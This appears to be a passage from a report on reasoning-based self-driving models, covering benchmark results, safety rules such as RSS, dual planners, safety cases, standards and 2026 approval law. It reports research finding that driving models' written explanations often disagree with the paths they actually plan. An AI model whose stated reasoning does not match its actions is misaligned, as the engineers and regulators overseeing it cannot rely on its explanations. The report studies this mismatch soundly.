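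The planning gains over version 1.5 are small. On 1,434 difficult recorded samples, NVIDIA reports that the path error fell from 0.916 to 0.911 metres, or about half a percent. In 913 simulated scenes, the closed-loop score rose from 1.37 ± 0.10 to 1.50 ± 0.13, but these ranges overlap. The score for written reasoning rose from 0.414 to 0.433, still below the 0.502 of GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that scored highest in that comparison.

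NVIDIA has also released AlpaGym, software for reinforcement learning in closed-loop simulation. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents it as a way to expose compounding errors. A model can train in AlpaGym whether or not it writes out its reasons.

### KITScenes LongTail: comparing the words with the driving

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested whether models drive the way their explanations describe. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 real nine-second scenes from in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest, of which they used 400 for testing. The scenes include accidents, road closures, construction zones, snow, night driving and overtaking above 100 km/h. Some of these situations are rare in research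 datasets but more common on the road.

A model receives the car's past movement, camera images and an instruction, such as to overtake a truck on the right, and plans the next five seconds. To measure whether the model's explanation agrees with its plan, a program looks in the explanation for a speed action and a steering action for the first three seconds, and another of each for the last two. For each action, it turns the relevant text into a list of numbers and picks the standard action whose list is most similar.

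Another program works out the four actions from the planned path. At speeds up to 60 km/h, it counts a sideways shift of less than 0.5 metres as straight, 0.5 to 1.5 metres as steering slightly, and anything more as steering left or right. If a model wrote "steer slightly left" but planned to move 1.6 metres left to avoid a mattress, its words and its path would count as inconsistent.

Wagner and colleagues also scored the paths from 0 to 10 by comparing them with three reference paths for each scene. A path like the expert's scores 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores 7, and a reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction scores 4. Leaving the road scores 1 and crashing scores 0. For the first three kinds of path, the program deducts up to two points for jerky or winding motion, then multiplies the result by the path's similarity to the reference. For example, a smooth path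 with a similarity of 0.75 to the wrong-speed reference scores 0.75 × 7 = 5.25.

A path that resembles none of the references normally gets 3.5. Three references per scene can't cover every kind of mistake, so a plan that hits a mattress could get 3.5 if nobody had drawn a similar crash. The test is also open-loop, and on scenes from Bench2Drive its score had a correlation of 0.59 with the closed-loop driving score. That makes it a rough guide to closed-loop driving, though a better one than distance from the expert's path.

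### Stated actions and executed actions

The researchers tested ten reasoning models without training them on the dataset. The last column of this table shows the results when a simple motion model carries out the actions described in each reasoning model's explanation, instead of following the path that the reasoning model produced.

| Model | Score of its own path | Scenes where all four actions agree | Score of its stated actions |
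|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 28.6% | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39.1% | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 15.9% | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14.0% | 4.69 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 50.3% | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 43.5% | 4.55 |
| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 2.7% | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 38.9% | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 | 33.4% | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 | 29.7% | 3.89 |

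The models' words and paths disagreed on at least one action in 50 to 97% of scenes. They still disagreed when the three general-purpose models wrote in Spanish or Chinese. Alpamayo 2 planned best, but its words matched its path on all four actions in only 14% of scenes.

That 14% overstates the mismatch, because one wrong action out of four is enough to fail a scene. Counted individually, 56% of Alpamayo 2's actions agreed with its explanations. Alpamayo's training explanations also cover at most one speed decision and one steering decision, starting with the car's first reaction, so they may cover little of the last two seconds. Agreement on single actions rose to 67% when the second most likely reading of the text was also accepted. A third of the actions still disagreed, which is far too many for an engineer to rely on the explanation to predict what the car will do.

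For eight of the ten models, the stated actions scored higher than the model's own path. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models mostly reason well but turn their decisions into poor paths. The evidence is good for some models, such as AutoVLA and Molmo2-ER, but the gains for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash were no larger than the variation between runs. The researchers had also tuned the motion model on expert drives from the same dataset, which helped the stated actions but not the models' own paths. General-purpose models had to write their paths as 25 pairs of coordinates, and some may just be bad at writing coordinates.

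The two Alpamayo models did better with their own paths. This doesn't prove that their stated decisions were worse, because words such as "steer slightly left" leave out a lot of detail. Even when the motion model executed the expert's true actions, it scored only 5.93, although the expert's exact path would score 10.

### Is the reasoning responsible for the better driving?

Wagner and colleagues say that reasoning models generalise better to their scenes. Alpamayo 2, Alpamayo 1.5 and OneVL outscored DMAD (3.52), UniAD (3.29) and Epona (2.74), which do not reason in words. But AutoVLA, which does reason in words, scored 3.13, below DMAD and UniAD.

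These models also differ in size and training data. In NVIDIA's own tests, using a language model with 7 billion weights instead of 0.5 billion lowered the path error by 11%, close to the gain on difficult scenes from adding explanations. Alpamayo 2 is far larger than either, and its high score may come from its size, its 115,000 hours of video or its general training rather than from the reasons it writes.

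A more direct test is to remove the reasoning and change nothing else. Withholding Alpamayo 2's explanation from its path decoder changed the score from 5.06 to 5.10, which is within the variation between runs. Alpamayo 1.5's score went from 4.69 to 4.81, and AutoVLA's went from 3.13 to 3.30 when it wrote no explanation. OneVL's score fell slightly, from 3.91 to 3.85, without its hidden reasoning tokens. Its written explanation comes from a separate part of the network and does not affect the path.

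The researchers also made the two Alpamayo models choose words more randomly until the explanations were nonsense. Agreement fell sharply, but the path scores fell much less. The action expert can get most of the information it needs from the images, and its training loss allows this.

These results are consistent with NVIDIA's comparison of models with the same size and data. NVIDIA compared models trained with and without explanations, while Wagner and colleagues removed the explanations only after training. Learning to explain a scene may lead the network to represent causes, such as a closed lane, more clearly in its internal values for the images. This could improve the path even if the written words have little effect on it. To test this, researchers could train two otherwise identical Alpamayo models, one with explanations and one without, then run both on KITScenes LongTail with the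 words hidden.

The comparison with general-purpose models is also uneven because those models, and the ones built for robots, received only the current front-camera image, while the driving models received views all around the car. A model without a rear view may miss an overtaking car and plan badly even if it reasons well, so the lower scores of the front-camera models are weak evidence that general knowledge is less useful than driving data.

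Other results suggest, but do not prove, that reasoning in words helps. *Alpamayo-R1* notes that Poutine, a driving model that writes out its reasoning, won Waymo's 2025 competition on unusual scenes. Its designers had also trained it with reinforcement learning, so the win does not show how much the reasoning contributed. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller planner written notes about hazards, risk and intended manoeuvres. It reports better results on Waymo's dataset than the methods it was compared with, and tests that removed parts of the system suggest that the notes helped. Both results also come from open-loop tests.

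### Delay and onboard computing

Generating an explanation slows a driving model down. On an NVIDIA RTX 6000 Pro graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to process a scene with a 40-token explanation and 29 milliseconds without one. NVIDIA gives 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for driving in real time, so the model barely meets it when it generates an explanation.

At 20 metres per second, a car travels 1.4 metres in 70 milliseconds, compared with 30 metres while a surprised human reacts. But a difficult scene may need a longer explanation. At the same writing speed, 400 tokens would take 0.7 seconds, during which the car would travel 14 metres. *Alpamayo-R1* suggests that later versions could reason only when a scene is ambiguous or dangerous. The car would then need a reliable way to detect such scenes, but some of the models in Fail2Drive planned to drive into obstacles without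 any sign of having detected the danger.

Memory is another limit, since Alpamayo 2 Super needs about 70 gigabytes. It is meant for training smaller models that would run on Thor, NVIDIA's computer for cars. Those models might copy its paths well but its explanations badly, and they might lose some of the general knowledge that was the reason for starting with a large language model.

In HERMES, the large model would run in the cloud and only the smaller planner in the car. But Tang and colleagues prepared the notes in advance for their experiments, so the results do not include the time needed to send images to the cloud and wait for an answer. Notes that arrive a second late may still help with a construction zone that is visible from far away, but not with a mattress that falls off the van ahead.

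## Adding explicit rules and physical limits, and arguing that the car is safe

A computer can evaluate a braking formula much faster than a language model can write a sentence, so an explicit rule may still help with a sudden hazard, such as a mattress falling off the van ahead. Developers can add such rules to the training loss, the path generator, a checker that rejects bad paths, or a second planner that can take over. A rule applied while the car is driving controls it more directly than a training penalty does, but depends on what the car detects at that moment.

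### Penalties and guidance in DriveSafer

Sural and Rajkumar designed DriveSafer to reduce the number of zero scores that DiffusionDrive got on NAVSIM. They added training penalties for leaving the drivable area, for jerky motion and for coming too close to other road users. For each planned position and each nearby road user, the closeness penalty is:

max(0, d_col − d)

Here d is the distance between the two, and d_col is a threshold that people chose. With a threshold of 2 metres (an invented figure), passing a cyclist at 1.5 metres adds 0.5 to the sum, and passing at 3 metres adds nothing. This makes close passes less likely but doesn't rule them out, because the trained network doesn't use the formula when it drives.

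DriveSafer therefore applies written rules again while it plans. It makes altered copies of the network's top-ranked path, changing the heading or speed by 5% or shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It adds the network's second- and third-ranked paths, scores all the candidates for safety using a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and picks the safest.

The number of zero scores fell from 653 to 340. Zeros for leaving the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, but the overall score for avoiding collisions rose only from 98.2 to 98.3, probably because the map gives the edge of the road directly, whereas the program has to forecast where other road users will go. Sural and Rajkumar report only the combined effect of the penalties and the guidance, not how much each contributed. Their results also come from NAVSIM, which is open-loop.

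The guidance works only if the map is right, the car's estimated position is accurate to within a fraction of a lane, and the forecasts are good. Even then, the safest candidate may be unsafe. A car 1.8 metres wide has to move at least 1.6 metres sideways to clear a mattress 1.4 metres wide in the middle of its lane. DriveSafer's small shifts cannot produce that path, so one of the network's own three paths would have to avoid the mattress. The collision score also covers only road users, so it may not count the mattress.

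### A checker with a following-distance rule

A checker compares the planned path with written limits before the car carries it out. Its designers do not need to know how the network works. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of limits for this purpose called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, such as not hitting anyone from behind and taking care where visibility is poor. For a car that follows another, the minimum gap is:

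d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)²/(2·a_brake) − v_f²/(2·a_front)

Here v_r is the speed of the following car and v_f that of the car in front. The formula is for the worst case, in which the front car brakes at a_front while the following car accelerates at a_acc for its whole response time ρ and only then brakes, at a_brake. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a_acc, a_brake and a_front are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The minimum gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

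Whenever the gap falls below the minimum, the car must brake at a_brake or harder after the response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. The gap must become too small before a collision can happen, and at that moment the car still has just enough room to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies RSS distances for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

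The proof assumes that the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than a_front, that the following car can brake at a_brake, and that the perception system measures the distance and speeds correctly. If the following car can only brake at 2 metres per second squared, perhaps because its tyres are worn, it needs a gap of about 96 metres. With the 40-metre gap that its checker approved, it would hit the stopped car in front at about 53 km/h, even though the checker applied its formula correctly.

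| Situation at 20 m/s | Own braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 4 | 8 | 40.4 m |
| Own car brakes poorly | 2 | 8 | 95.5 m |
| Both cars brake poorly | 2 | 2 | 20.5 m |
| Stationary obstacle ahead | 4 | – | 65.4 m |
| Stationary obstacle, own car brakes poorly | 2 | – | 120.5 m |

The third row shows that a slippery road does not always require a longer gap under this formula, because the front car also takes longer to stop. But if the front car reaches a dry patch, or hits something and stops abruptly, 20.5 metres is far too short.

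Designers cannot solve this by choosing extreme values. If they assume that the front car can stop instantly, the formula treats every car ahead as a stationary obstacle. At 20 metres per second, each car would have to stay more than three seconds behind the one in front, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow, so the car would have to detect these conditions.

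RSS also limits how the car can go round a mattress. If two cars are driving towards each other in one lane at 20 metres per second, and both brake at 4 metres per second squared, RSS requires a gap of at least about 131 metres. A checker using these values would reject a swerve into the oncoming lane that brought the car closer than this to an approaching vehicle.

The guarantee covers only crashes that the car causes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call absolute safety impossible because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop another driver from steering into it. They all worked at Mobileye, but anyone can check the formula.

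### NVIDIA's two planners

A checker that rejects a path needs another path to replace it. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses, has a complete second planner. NVIDIA describes the software as an end-to-end system with a "parallel classical safety stack", meaning conventional modular software. TechDefused's *Nvidia at CES* reports that NVIDIA developed the second stack over five to seven years and that its decisions are fully traceable.

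According to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a report on an industry event in Japan, both planners generate a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates the two and picks one in real time. Nikkei Business does not give the criteria the layer uses. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* calls the layer a "policy and safety evaluator". A consultant at the Japanese event said that combining written safety constraints with an end-to-end model had become the mainstream approach.

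This design protects the car if at least one planner has a safe path and the arbiter picks it. It helps less if the planners tend to fail at the same time. Suppose each planner misses one mattress in 1,000. If their failures are independent, they both miss the same mattress one time in a million. If a tenth of each planner's misses come from a shared cause, such as glare in a camera that both use, they both miss it about one time in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

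The CLA also won a top award from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. NVIDIA links the award to its software. But a Euro NCAP rating covers crash protection and active safety features, so it is weak evidence of how well the arbiter chooses.

### How added rules fail

A checker can stop the car when nothing is wrong. If it examines ten paths a second and wrongly rejects one in a million (an invented rate), it will do so about once every 28 hours of driving. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would have about 36,000 wrong rejections a day, some of them with another vehicle close behind. Engineers can loosen the limits, but the checker will then miss more real dangers.

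A rule can also forbid a sensible exception. A checker that never lets the car cross a solid line will reject every path round the mattress, much as the car waited behind it in the rulebook example. RSS requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, but that does not help here, because the car can avoid an accident by staying where it is. Designers would again have to write an exception for a blocked lane.

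The failure that is hardest to notice occurs when the checker misses the same object as the network. If the checker gets its obstacles from the network's own list, and a mattress on the road is missing from that list, the planned path passes every test. In Fail2Drive, a separate check on the raw lidar points might have caught the obstacle that TransFuser++ missed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly recommend that at least two independent subsystems detect every object.

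Despite these problems, written limits are easier to repair than a network. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that developers should be able to fix a reproducible mistake immediately without making the rest of the driving worse. An engineer can change one threshold in a checker and rerun its tests, whereas retraining a network can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the mistake.

### Building a safety case for a black box

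A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. A developer can make one for a black-box model without explaining every decision the model makes, if the claims are narrow enough to test. For example, a tester could refute the claim that, on dry city streets at up to 50 km/h, the car hits fewer than one in 100 stationary obstacles in its lane, whereas "the car handles obstacles" is too broad to test.

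The safety argument starts with the operating limits, because they reduce what the rest of it has to cover. If the developer has no evidence that the car is safe on ice, it can keep the car off the road in freezing weather. The developer then needs a reliable way to tell when the limit applies, since a bridge can freeze while the rest of the road stays clear.

Tests then have to cover the remaining situations, with both new and familiar obstacles. Mileage alone cannot provide enough evidence about rare events. Simulation can produce far more rare events, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator that accurately predicts one driving policy's crashes may be wrong about another's. A new version of the network may confuse human drivers by doing something odd, and the simulated drivers may not react as real ones would. The developer therefore has to recheck the simulator against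 real driving after major changes.

Some scenes will still be unlike anything in the tests, so the car needs a monitor that detects unfamiliar input. One method compares the network's internal values with those its training data produced. Another runs several networks and raises an alarm when they disagree, but networks that learned the same shortcut will make the same mistake and trigger no alarm. Developers could test a monitor on Fail2Drive's paired routes, where it should raise more alarms on the new route than on the familiar one. Monitors can also fail, as Tesla's system for detecting poor visibility did.

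An alarm is useful only if the car can then do something safe. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes the fail-safe as the car's ability to bring itself to a safe stop when its main functions fail and nobody is there to take over. From 20 metres per second, a gentle stop at 2 metres per second squared takes ten seconds and 100 metres, and the car has to keep steering well throughout. Stopping in lane may also be dangerous on a motorway, and the Waymo taxis that stalled during the San Francisco power cut held up an emergency vehicle.

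The safety argument has to continue after the car goes on sale. If the developer records each planned path, each veto and each alarm, investigators can tell whether the network planned badly or the checker rejected a good plan. An incident may also contradict a claim in the safety case, and the developer should then narrow the operating limits or change the car.

### What explanations can add

Some methods explain a network's decision after the fact. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that influenced the output most. A counterfactual explanation changes the input slightly and shows how the output changes. Other explanations, such as readable maps of the scene or reasons written in words, are part of the model.

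Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that explanations can improve safety as well as public trust. Explanations can help engineers find a shortcut the model has learned before it causes a crash. If a saliency map for a lane change highlights the traffic cones but not the obstacle, engineers know to test whether the model is relying on the cones.

A map that highlights the mattress is much weaker evidence, because the network may have detected the mattress and still planned to drive into it. Written reasons have a similar problem, since the reasons Alpamayo 2 gave often did not match its path. Counterfactual tests, such as removing the cones to see whether PlanT 2.0 still changed lanes, are the most useful for a safety case because they test behaviour directly.

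Even a true explanation covers only the scenes that somebody examined. Atakishiyev and colleagues repeat four safety problems that Salay and colleagues identified in learned software. Explanations directly address only one of them, which is that people cannot interpret the model. The other three are that training runs can give different results on the same data, the data may leave out dangerous situations, and the measured error rate may be unreliable.

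### What the standards ask for

Three standards help developers decide what belongs in a safety case. None of them requires the driving network to contain readable rules.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that happens even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera and a network both work as designed but fail to detect a mattress. The older companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip. Developers following ISO 21448 must identify the conditions in which the car's intended functions fall short, reduce the risk in the dangerous scenarios they know about, and search for the ones they don't. They must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep.

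UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole self-driving product, including its maintenance and its learned parts. Developers must address each item in its long lists of hazards and weaknesses, or justify leaving it out. The standard also requires independent assessment and measurements that show whether the safety case still holds once the cars are in use. It sets no pass mark for driving. Koopman, who led the original drafting, has an interest in its success.

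ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the AI components of road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the AI component, show that the training and test data suit its intended use, analyse its errors and keep monitoring it after release. In the mattress example, they would have to justify how they covered unusual obstacles in the data, but could let the network learn how to respond.

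### Approval law in December 2026

The UN's new regulation on automated driving is not yet in force. The UN forum that writes vehicle rules adopted it in June 2026, and the United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the participating countries in an official notice on 30 July. The draft becomes a regulation unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

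The UN regulation on automated driving systems covers systems that do the driving themselves for at least part of a journey, but not driver assistance, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UN News (2026) lists audited safety management, credible test environments, continuous monitoring and onboard data recording among the requirements. According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies more on these requirements and the safety case than on strict pass/fail tests.

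The "competent and careful" driver standard leaves a lot to interpretation. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed text for the UN's guidance published by GlobalAutoRegs, calls this driver a "technology-neutral comparator" and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard. One manufacturer might use crash statistics and another a mathematical model of an attentive driver, and neither would have to write the standard into the network as rules.

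The European Union has had rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, require performance tests and documentation that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. This documentation requirement concerns the risk the system creates rather than how it stores its knowledge.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses nearly the same standard as the UN. It requires the government to write safety principles meant to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must drive acceptably safely and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The Act therefore does not require perfect compliance, nor does it require developers to encode the Highway Code. In 2025, the government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

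Tesla's supervised system falls under different rules because a human remains responsible. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026 under UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance (The Next Web, *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised*, 2026). RDW also used Article 39 of the EU's approval regulation, which allows exemptions for new technology that does not comply with existing rules.

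RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and a check of Tesla's data and statistics. RDW compared Teslas using the system in Europe with recent Teslas without it, which is fairer than comparing them with the average car. It concluded that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance because it strictly monitors the driver. The conclusion therefore applies to the software and the driver together. RDW does not mention readable rules inside the network and keeps some details confidential for commercial reasons.

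RDW also reports about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", though it does not define "relevant". At the American fatality rate, human drivers would cause about 0.16 deaths over that distance, so the absence of a fatal crash would be weak evidence of safety. RDW requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones.

An EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population (UNN, *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU*, 2026). In late November, 12 states were in favour of approving Tesla's FSD, by the count in Prior's *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (2026), but three more would be enough only if the population condition were also met. ETSC, a European road-safety group, says in its *Q&A* (2026) that a vote could take place on 15 December. It objects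 to systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel and that start manoeuvres themselves.

According to their official texts and notices, none of these approval regimes requires readable rules inside the model, but regulators can still approve readable limits on what the car does. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026 RDW accepted a Tesla request to reduce how far the system may exceed the speed limit in Europe from 50% to 10%. On a 50 km/h street, that lowers the highest permitted speed from 75 to 55 km/h. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, it shortens the emergency braking distance from about 32 metres to 17, provided that the car has the right speed limit.
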